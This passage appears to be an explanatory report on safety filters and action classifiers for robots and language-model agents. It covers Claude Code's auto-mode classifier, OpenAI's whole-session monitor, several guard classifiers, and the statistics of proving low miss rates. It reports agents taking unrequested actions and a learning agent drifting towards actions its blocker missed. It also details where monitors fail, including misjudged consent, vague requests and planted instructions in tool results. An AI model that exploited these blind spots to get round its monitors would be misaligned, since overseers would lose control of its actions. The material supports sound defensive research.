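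The filter was also far from reliable under familiar conditions. In the main tests, which used familiar objects and camera images, the arm hit an object it should have avoided in 46 per cent of grabbing runs and 72 per cent of wiping runs, compared with 76 and 84 per cent without a filter. Using a separate filter for each object led to more collisions in grabbing (56 per cent) but fewer in wiping (58 per cent). A single filter for many rules saves training, but it was neither consistently safer nor consistently more dangerous than several specialised ones.

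All the new rules followed patterns from training, with a different object, colour or shape. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is still limited to the types of rule it has learned. After learning "avoid the wine bottle", it could attempt "avoid the moka pot", but its training doesn't prepare it for a different type of rule, such as "keep the cup upright".

### Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous

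A blocker may give an unfamiliar situation a confident but wrong score. One remedy is to estimate how familiar the situation is and block anything too unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a blocker of this kind for robots, built on a learned world model.

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car that has to stay out of two areas. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the imagined car suddenly jumped to a safe place. A filter that checked only the predicted image would have classified it as safe and familiar. They therefore measure whether the prediction itself is reliable.

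They train several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network gives a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. The program then calculates

u = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions

The subtraction separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. If all the networks give a coin a 50% chance of heads, they agree, so u is 0. If half give heads a 100% chance and half give it 0%, each prediction is certain but the combined prediction is still 50%, so u is high. High disagreement suggests that the training data was not enough to determine what happens next.

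The filter counts a state as a failure if the robot has violated a known rule or if u is above a cutoff. It looks ahead using the same kind of worst-margin score as Tabbara and colleagues, so the robot avoids actions that would leave it with no familiar way to avoid failure. The fallback policy steers the robot back towards situations the model can predict.

#### Choosing the cutoff

The conformal method described earlier limits misses by setting a threshold from recorded hazards. This is impossible here because nobody has examples of situations that are missing from the data. Seo and colleagues instead use recorded familiar runs, which limits false alarms. For each run, they take a value of u that only a small share of its steps exceed, and they calibrate the cutoff on these values. With a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent, at least 95 per cent of new runs from the same source should stay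 below the cutoff on nearly every step.

This guarantee does not cover how many dangerous situations the filter will catch. In one test, the model was trained only on 1,000 safe trips by the simulated car. With the calibrated cutoff, the filter recognised 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones. Raising the cutoff by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 per cent.

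#### What caution costs

A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues compared filters over 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
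| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Adding disagreement reduced failures from 300 to 200 per 1,000 runs, but unfinished runs rose from about 10 to 80, and the filter intervened about five times as often. The success rate still rose slightly. Blocking on total uncertainty, which includes ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of runs unfinished.

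The researchers also tested the method with a real arm and a tower of wooden blocks. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the filter that used disagreement than with the one that checked only for known failures.

These tests covered gaps in the training data, an easier problem than moving to a new environment. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unexpected visual distractions appear. In a new kitchen, every action might be unfamiliar, and the filter would either block them all or rely on a fallback policy that has never worked there. Several networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, so a low u doesn't prove that an action is safe.

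If a person judged the unfamiliar actions, their answers would gradually make the new environment familiar to the blocker. The team would also need examples of hazards from the new environment to reset the ordinary blocking threshold, because the old conformal limit no longer holds there. Like the first set of labels, these examples are easiest to collect while the agent is still unskilled.

### Does safety transfer less well than skill?

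Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do the tasks, because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complex way.

Suppose a drone has to fly to a target with an obstacle in the way. If the target moves slightly, a pilot who ignores obstacles barely changes course, but a pilot who avoids them may have to switch from passing on the left to passing on the right. A learner that has seen both pilots' routes to one target can therefore guess the first pilot's route to a nearby target more easily than the second's.

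#### The mathematical argument

Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of systems, in which the next state is

A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

A, B, D and R are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets the agent's penalty for being in each state, while R sets the penalty for its actions. Each task has two versions of the best rule for turning states into actions. One ignores safety and performs best on average. The safe version performs best under the worst disturbances of limited total size.

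They compare how sharply the two rules change with the task, using the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of the change in the rule to the change in the task. If the constant is 2, the rule for a task 0.1 away from a familiar one differs by at most 0.2. If it is 100, the rule may differ by as much as 10, so the familiar task is a much poorer guide.

Under several technical conditions, the constant for the safe rule is at least

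α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4 × ‖B‖² × ‖R⁻¹‖))

times the constant for the unsafe one. The double bars measure the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the matrices line up. In a system with a single state variable, with B and R both equal to 1, α is 1 and the expression becomes 1 / (6 × A). If A is 0.01, the safe rule is at least 16 times as sensitive to the task. If A is 0.2, the formula gives only 0.83, which does not establish that the safe rule is more sensitive at all. In the researchers' numerical tests, however, the safe rule was consistently more sensitive, including when the conditions of the proof did not hold.

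#### Experiments with agents that imitate a teacher

Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They measured error as how far the agent's actions were from the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
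| Simulated quadcopter | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer-records software | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer-records software | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

For the quadcopter, a new task meant flying to a new place. In the other setting, a small language model carried out office tasks in a simulated web browser, and its safety rules included telling the user before saving personal information. In both settings, the agents copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the error from copying a safe teacher was six to eight times the error from copying an unsafe one for the quadcopter, and about one and a half times for the office tasks.

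The errors measure differences from the teacher and do not count accidents. An agent that passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the teacher may have a large error and still fly safely. However, the results do support the claim that safe behaviour is harder to predict for a new task, even when an agent has learned to behave safely on old ones.

#### How far the argument reaches a separate blocker

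Slutzky and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that its agents learned safety by imitation. An imitating agent has to produce a complete safe course of action for each task, while a blocker only has to recognise which actions are unsafe, and that often doesn't depend on the task.

In the quadcopter experiment, the forbidden areas stayed in the same places when the target moved. Whether a burst of thrust will take the quadcopter into one of them depends on its position, speed and tilt, so moving the target may change the whole safe route without changing any of the blocker's labels. A critic that assumes the safest possible later actions, like the one Tabbara and colleagues use, has the same advantage. The critic that Srinivasan and colleagues use has less of it, because its scores depend on how the agent behaves afterwards.

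A new target can still lead the agent to obstacles that the blocker has never seen, but more labels from those unfamiliar states can solve this problem. The complexity that Slutzky and colleagues describe is a different problem, which would remain even if the agent had learned every training task perfectly.

This argument applies more directly to a blocker when the task determines what is dangerous. A kitchen robot should normally keep a knife away from people, but not when someone has asked it to hand them the knife. The blocker has to take the instruction into account, and a small change in wording may reverse the right decision. The argument also applies to the choice of a fallback action, since a safe replacement that helps with one task may obstruct another. Preparing for disturbances is even harder to leave to a blocker, because it means adjusting every action slightly, and there may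 be no single action to block.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) provides some evidence that a separate check transfers better. The researchers trained agents to manage diabetes in simulated patients, using eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Agents that met the limits during training often violated them with new patients. The researchers then added a filter that rejected unsafe actions, using learned models of how a patient responds to treatment. With two of the stronger algorithms, the filter increased the time that patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range by 13 to 14 per cent.

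The same policies became safer when a separate filter checked their actions. But the experiment changed the patients and kept the task the same, so it does not test the claim about new tasks. The filter also predicted the consequences of each action, which a classifier trained on a person's labels does not do. A more direct test would be to train a blocker on flights to some of the quadcopter's targets and count its misses and false blocks on flights to the others.

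## Classifiers that approve or block the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by writing commands and calling tools, which are programs that let it search the web, edit files or send messages. A blocker can check each command before the computer runs it, just as the Pong blocker checked each move of the paddle. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the check as

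y = f(a, H, u, T)

Here a is the proposed tool call, H the history of earlier actions and their results, u the user's request and T the descriptions of the available tools. The output y is a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". H, u and T together replace the game frame. They can be many pages long, so the classifier f is often a language model too.

Developers commonly train these agents with reinforcement learning, but the agent is usually not learning while the check runs. The Road Runner agent drifted towards actions its blocker missed. A coding agent whose training has ended can't do this, but one trained with the same check in place could. Even after training, an agent's behaviour may change within a session, because it can read in its record that the blocker stopped a command and try something else.

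An agent working in a file system can usually pause while a classifier checks its next command, which a moving car cannot do. But the agent can write any command, so no single fallback action, like "up" in Pong, is a suitable replacement for every blocked command.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. It originally asked the user to approve each command or file change by default, and users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in early 2026, describes a setting in which a classifier approves actions instead:

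1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a command to delete old branches (separate lines of work on the same code).
2. If the call only reads or searches files, it runs without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, which runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
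4. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the call runs.
5. If it flags the call, the classifier reads the same text again and reasons step by step before deciding.
6. If it still objects, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
7. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

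Saunders and colleagues used labelled frames to teach their network what to block, whereas Anthropic writes its standards as instructions. More than twenty rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or changing things that belong to other people. The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. If the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should block the deletion of branches on a shared server, because the deletion is irreversible and the user's vague request may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

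Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input. It removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to influence the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

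Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls as input, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Leaving out some information therefore helped, unlike in the maze experiments.

### Anthropic's published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The figures are self-reported.

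| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The quick check alone would have stopped about 850 of the ordinary calls, and the two stages together stopped about 40. Dangerous commands are rare, so false blocks may still outnumber correct ones, but after a false block the agent usually only has to try again. The second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught, so misses rise.

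The 17 per cent represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, not giving it permission to overwrite the project's history. As with the kitchen robot and the knife, whether to block an action depends on the instruction.

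*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written so that the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design. Of the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier let through 70 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 32 per cent of the safe ones.

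Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 per cent to the deliberately ambiguous requests. Their result suggests that users who give vague instructions get much less protection than the published average, but it is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks before and after these changes, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks between the two tests. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the updated version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier one had caught.

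### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human overseers. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the program replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

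The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same.

A person would also have been a poor backup, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through (5 per cent). They caught 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15 per cent), so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to notice too.

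The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own project. Claude Code users do pay attention to some requests, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans it shows them but only 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions. The study therefore compares the classifier with people approving requests out of habit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

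### Judging a sequence of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checking one action at a time can be too narrow. The company had given its staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access.

Each step an agent takes can look acceptable even though the steps together lead to something the user would never approve. For example, an agent with permission to delete outdated files might remove them one at a time until an archive is empty. A classifier that judges each deletion separately could allow them all.

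OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole record as it grows and checks for signs that the model is crossing a limit set by the user or the system. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses to be low in severity. It has not published rates of misses or false alarms, so outsiders cannot compare the monitor with auto mode.

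A monitor of this kind may detect a problem only after several steps have run. That is acceptable if the harm builds up gradually, but a single command that wipes a database still needs a check beforehand. Auto mode combines both approaches when its main agent delegates work to a second agent. The classifier checks each of the second agent's actions individually, then reviews their full history when the work is done.

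A classifier that is good at judging whole records is not necessarily good at judging single steps, or vice versa. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several classifiers on both tasks. The classifier from *AgentDoG* (2026), which uses whole records as its test set, judged 74 per cent of whole records correctly but only 53 per cent of single steps. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained on single steps, judged 84 per cent of steps and 72 per cent of records correctly. The tests used different examples, so these gaps are only a rough guide.

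### Websites and tools missing from the training data

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a classifier recognises risky actions on unfamiliar websites. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 sites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Searching a site is safe, adding an item to a basket is low-risk, and posting a public review is high-risk. The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter classifier that reads a screenshot with the proposed action marked on it.

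| Test set | Actions | High-risk actions recognised before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New actions, mostly on familiar websites | 495 | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| New websites of a familiar kind | 650 | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Rarely visited websites | 143 | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| New kinds of website (social media and entertainment) | 1,669 | 22.3% | 66.8% |

The model did no worse on new websites, but on new kinds of website it missed a third of the high-risk actions. Some of these errors might not matter in use, because a user who chooses to stop low-risk actions as well would also stop high-risk actions mislabelled "low". The model also raised false alarms, such as rating a "Checkout" button high-risk although clicking it did not yet place an order. The researchers concluded that the classifier was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

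To test whether TS-Guard generalizes to new tools and tasks, Mou and colleagues trained it on one collection of agent records and on three subject areas from another, called ASB. They then evaluated it on the other seven areas of ASB and on two benchmarks not used in training. The last column is calculated from their published accuracy and the number of steps in each set.

| Test set | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps stopped |
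|---|---|---|
| ASB, seven new subject areas | 93.9% | about 4% |
| AgentDojo | 89.5% | about 7% |
| AgentHarm | 97.0% | about 46% |

TS-Guard caught the largest share of unsafe steps in AgentHarm, but it also blocked nearly half of the safe ones. These figures count steps that the annotators labeled controversial as unsafe, which makes the standard stricter.

Classifiers built to detect harmful text transfer less well. In the same tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 81 per cent of unsafe steps in AgentHarm, but only 22 per cent in AgentDojo and 15 per cent in ASB. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports 54 per cent for AgentDojo in a different set-up, with 10 per cent false blocks. Many of AgentDojo's dangers come from planted instructions that make an agent misuse an ordinary tool. A command to send money to the wrong account contains no offensive words, so a classifier looking for harmful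 text has little to detect.

### Cheap labels and shared errors

Finding hazards by hand also takes time on the web. The WebGuard annotators had up to an hour to explore each site before recording actions. They found 1,108 high-risk actions, which works out to up to ten minutes of exploration per action, compared with a little over two minutes of oversight per hazard in Pong.

A language model can write hazards to order, so nobody has to wait for an agent to attempt one. In the time-cost formula, both the human time per example and the number of examples per hazard become very small. The StepGuard researchers produced their training data in this way:

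1. A program plans a task that contains one unsafe step.
2. A simulator plays out the plan and invents the result of each tool call.
3. The program returns to the moment before the unsafe step and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the step, and in the other it finds a safe alternative.
4. The program also generates a harmless task that uses the same tools.
5. Each action receives a label and an explanation. Fixed rules check the format, a language model checks whether the scenario makes sense, and the program discards examples that fail.

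The safe and unsafe versions are identical up to the risky step, so the classifier can't succeed just by learning that a certain tool is dangerous. StepGuard also works on tests that other people built. It classified 95.7 per cent of steps in AgentDojo correctly, compared with 91.7 per cent for TS-Guard. When it guarded agents on two benchmarks, it cut successful attacks by 77 per cent and lowered the agents' task completion rate by only 2.8 percentage points.

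A classifier can inherit the mistakes of the model that labels its training data. In *SilentCall* (2026), a single language model wrote the tool calls, labelled them and scored the quality of its own labels, so the small classifier trained on them learned to copy that model's judgements. If the labelling model consistently marks one hazard in twenty as safe, a classifier that copies it perfectly will miss the same hazards. Testing the classifier on held-out labels from the same model will show no misses, however many labels are generated.

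The examples can have the same problem as the labels. The test set in *AgentDoG* comes from the same generating process as its training data, so it can't reveal hazards that this process never produces. Vision-language models that label robot images carry a similar risk. A simulator can at least measure whether a bottle fell over, but it can't measure whether a user would have agreed to a command.

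Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison could also be biased towards auto mode if the grader makes the same mistakes about consent as the classifier. The grader would then miss harmful actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, while still detecting those that a careless person approved. People could test for this bias by grading a sample of the same sessions without knowing which setting each one used.

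## Testing whether a blocker is good enough to rely on

A blocker might catch all 120 hazards in a test. How much this proves depends on how many hazards the agent will propose in use and whether they resemble the ones in the test. For a long run, the test needs far more hazards than most teams can collect by hand.

### Five measures to read together

A test report should give five numbers:

- misses per hazard
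- false blocks per safe action
- catastrophes per run
- tasks completed, compared with the same agent without a blocker
- calls to a person for a decision

Suppose the robot vacuum makes 100 cleaning runs of 100 moves each, and one move in each run would take it down the stairs. The table compares four made-up safeguards, assuming the person never makes a mistake.

| Safeguard | Hazards missed (of 100) | Safe moves stopped (of 9,900) | Falls | Runs finished | Calls |
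|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops every move | 0 | 9,900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allows every move | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a person about every move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Useful blocker | 2 | 99 | 2 | 95 | 30 |

A blocker can avoid all missed hazards by stopping every action, or all false alarms by allowing every action. Asking a person about every action looks perfect on the first four measures but saves no work. In practice it would also cause misses, because people who get many requests start approving them out of habit, as Anthropic's testers did.

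The number of catastrophes depends on the agent as well as the blocker. The trained Pong agent tried to enter the forbidden strip only about once in 83 episodes, so even with a blocker that stopped nothing, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of no catastrophe in 50 episodes. An agent can also avoid catastrophes by wandering around until time runs out. Kenton and colleagues therefore reported both the share of grids their agents solved and the share that ended in lava.

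### How misses add up over a run

If a blocker misses each hazard with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all K hazards in a run is (1 − m)^K. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − m)^K

At a rate of one hazard per 100,000 frames, the trained Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues would propose 1,000 hazards over 100 million frames. A blocker that misses 1 per cent of them would let about ten through, and its chance of blocking all 1,000 would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

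For a run with 1,000 hazards to have at least a 95 per cent chance of no catastrophe, (1 − m)^1,000 must be at least 0.95, where m is the miss rate. The miss rate can then be no higher than 0.000051, or one miss in about 19,500 hazards. The 2 per cent conformal limit in the maze experiment is about 390 times too high.

### What a test with no misses proves

Suppose a blocker catches all n hazards in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^n. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, because a blocker with a higher rate would have missed at least one hazard more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives

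m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same bound for small drug trials in which no patient comes to harm. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

Even if Saunders and colleagues had kept all 120 of their Pong hazards for testing and the blocker had caught every one, its miss rate could have been as high as 2.5 per cent, or about 25 catastrophes in 1,000 hazards.

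The two formulas together give the size of test needed for 95 per cent confidence that a run has at least a 95 per cent chance of no catastrophe:

n = K × log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58.4 × K

The test therefore needs about 58 hazards for every hazard the agent will propose in use. The 120 hazards from Pong would be enough for a run with two hazards. A run with 1,000 would need a test with about 58,400, and the blocker would have to catch every hazard in that test.

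Collecting that many at the pace of the Pong overseers would take 0.8 × 166 × 58,400 = 7.8 million seconds by the time formula, or about 90 days around the clock. The table shows how the work grows as the required miss rate falls, for a run with 1,000 hazards.

| Miss rate | Expected catastrophes | Chance of none | Test hazards needed, with no misses | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 300 | 11 hours |
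| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 3,000 | 4.6 days |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 30,000 | 46 days |
| 0.0051% | 0.05 | 95% | 58,400 | 90 days |

These times assume an untrained agent that often proposes hazards. With the careful Pong agent, collecting 58,400 hazards would take about 148 years. A program that steered the paddle towards the strip, so that every other observation was a hazard, would cut the time to 26 hours. However, the bound would then apply to the kind of hazards that program produces, which may differ from those a learning agent proposes.

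A blocker that is good enough can still fail the test. If it misses exactly one hazard in 19,500, it has a 95 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 58,400 and failing. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about one in 1.1 million. A test that allows one miss needs about 92,500 hazards. The team has to decide how many misses to allow before the test, because a team that keeps adding hazards after each miss can eventually get a pass.

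Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that the cars would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to show how reliably they avoid injuries and deaths. They concluded that developers need other ways of testing.

A human overseer who replaces the blocker and faces 1,000 hazards also needs a miss rate of about one in 19,500, and proving that rate takes just as many examples.

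The count of misses also depends on the labels, so even a count of zero leaves out any hazard the labeller overlooked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero harms.

### Why neighbouring frames are not separate evidence

The bound assumes that each hazard is an independent test of the blocker, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A blocker that recognises the danger in one of ten such frames will probably recognise it in the other nine, so the ten frames provide little more evidence than one.

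If the 58,400 hazards came from 5,840 approaches of ten frames each, and the blocker either caught or missed each approach as a whole, the effective sample size would be 5,840 and the upper bound on the miss rate would be ten times higher, at about 0.05 per cent. At that rate, the chance of facing 1,000 separate hazards without a catastrophe is about 60 per cent instead of 95 per cent. Taking one hazard from each episode, as Mootz and colleagues did in the maze, avoids most of this problem.

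The hazards a blocker faces in use can also be related, because a learning agent tends to repeat what works. Suppose a blocker always misses 1 per cent of the kinds of hazard and always catches the rest. If an agent picks one kind at random and tries it 1,000 times, there is a 99 per cent chance of no catastrophes and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The expected number is still ten, but the formula for independent misses does not account for the 1 per cent chance of 1,000 catastrophes.

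### Searching for failures

Most random tests cover situations the agent handles easily. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), for example, the control program of a four-legged robot fails in about 0.036 per cent of runs, so it takes about 2,800 random runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. A failure search instead tests the situations where failure is most likely.

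In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how likely an agent is to fail, given an episode's starting conditions. One task was to drive a simulated car along a track without hitting the wall, and the other was to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet.

The final humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, which is too rare for a predictor to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. The predictor also received the stage of training and how randomly the agent was acting. It could then learn from the weaker versions which starting positions were difficult. The search works as follows:

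1. The program draws many starting conditions at random.
2. The predictor scores each one.
3. The agent runs from the one with the highest score.
4. The program repeats this with new starting conditions until the agent fails.

The table gives the typical (median) cost of finding one failure, based on five agents per task. The search times include training the predictor.

| Task | Random testing | Failure search |
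|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes, 2.7 hours | 5 episodes, 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes, 77 hours | 33 episodes, 76 minutes |

A simpler method is to replay the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This was often faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those starting conditions but still fell when started from others.

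Researchers have since improved both the search and the predictor. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes a program that changes a starting condition step by step to raise its predicted chance of failure, rather than just picking the best of many random ones. On tasks with a parking car, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50 per cent more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were more varied. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends this program by making variety a second goal of the search.

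*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out two flaws in how earlier studies measured success. First, training records go out of date as the agent improves. When the researchers repeated the recorded parking tests with the final agent, it succeeded in more than half of the cases it had once failed. Second, searches that start from known failures can find the same ones again. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only failures that were missing from the records.

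The new predictor learns how episodes unfold, simulates several from each starting condition and estimates how often they end in failure. With 50 tests per search, its best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best earlier predictors. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found 0.5 in parking.

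All these studies tested agents without blockers. To use the method on a blocker, a team could count an episode as a failure if a hazard gets past the blocker. It could train the predictor on weaker versions, such as a blocker trained on fewer labels or the final blocker with a higher threshold. Weaker versions let more hazards through, so this work should be done in a simulator.

### From failures to a failure rate

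Failures found by a search show that an agent can fail, but not how often it will, because the search deliberately picks difficult cases. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test result a weight:

weight = how often the situation occurs in use / how often the test uses it

Suppose one starting position in 1,000 is difficult, and the agent fails from a tenth of those and never from the others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 200 random tests would probably show no failures. If half of the 200 tests use difficult positions, about ten will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.002/200, which is again 1 in 10,000.

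Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to choose the tests and measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 per cent of the time. The humanoid needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, and the car 750 instead of 11,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. Using the weighted estimates, they chose an agent more than three times as reliable.

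### What a search cannot certify

A search may find no failures only because the predictor gives low scores to situations where the agent does fail. The search then rarely tries those situations, and the weighted estimate of the failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues could rule this out because they had also run 20 million random episodes with the humanoid. A team able to run that many episodes would not need the search to estimate the failure rate.

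One precaution is to draw a fixed share of the tests from ordinary use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to calculate a bound on a rare failure rate. If one test in ten is ordinary, no test's weight can exceed 10, which limits how much a single unexpected failure can change the estimate. But if all 1,000 tests pass, only the 100 or so ordinary ones support a bound that holds however bad the predictor is. That bound is about 3 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if all 1,000 had been ordinary.

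A predictor trained on old failures may also miss new ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. The Road Runner agent failed in a new way when it began dying in the corner of the screen after 16 million frames. The parking predictor of Xu and colleagues was also weaker in unfamiliar situations. It ranked a random failure above a random success 82 per cent of the time on parking slots in its training data, but only 63 per cent of the time on other slots. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

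Searching for failures is useful for rejecting a blocker or finding what to repair. Accepting a blocker requires a bound on its failure rate, estimated from tests on representative hazards. The bound holds only while the hazards in use resemble those in the tests.

### An ordered test plan

The tests below start by checking the blocker's decisions on stored examples and end with an agent that tries to get past the blocker. The last two tests should run in a simulator or another setting where a catastrophe does no real harm. If the blocker fails a test and the team repairs it, testing should start again with new hazards, because the old ones have influenced the repair.

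1. **Held-out hazards.** The team estimates K, the number of hazards the agent will propose over the whole period of use, and collects about 58 times as many. It takes one per episode, from episodes that played no part in training the blocker or setting its threshold. It also measures false blocks on safe actions from the same episodes. A single miss should stop deployment, unless the team planned in advance for a larger test that allows one. So should a test that is too small for K, or a false-block rate that keeps the agent from doing its job. A team that can't collect enough hazards can plan a shorter run and keep a person watching after that.

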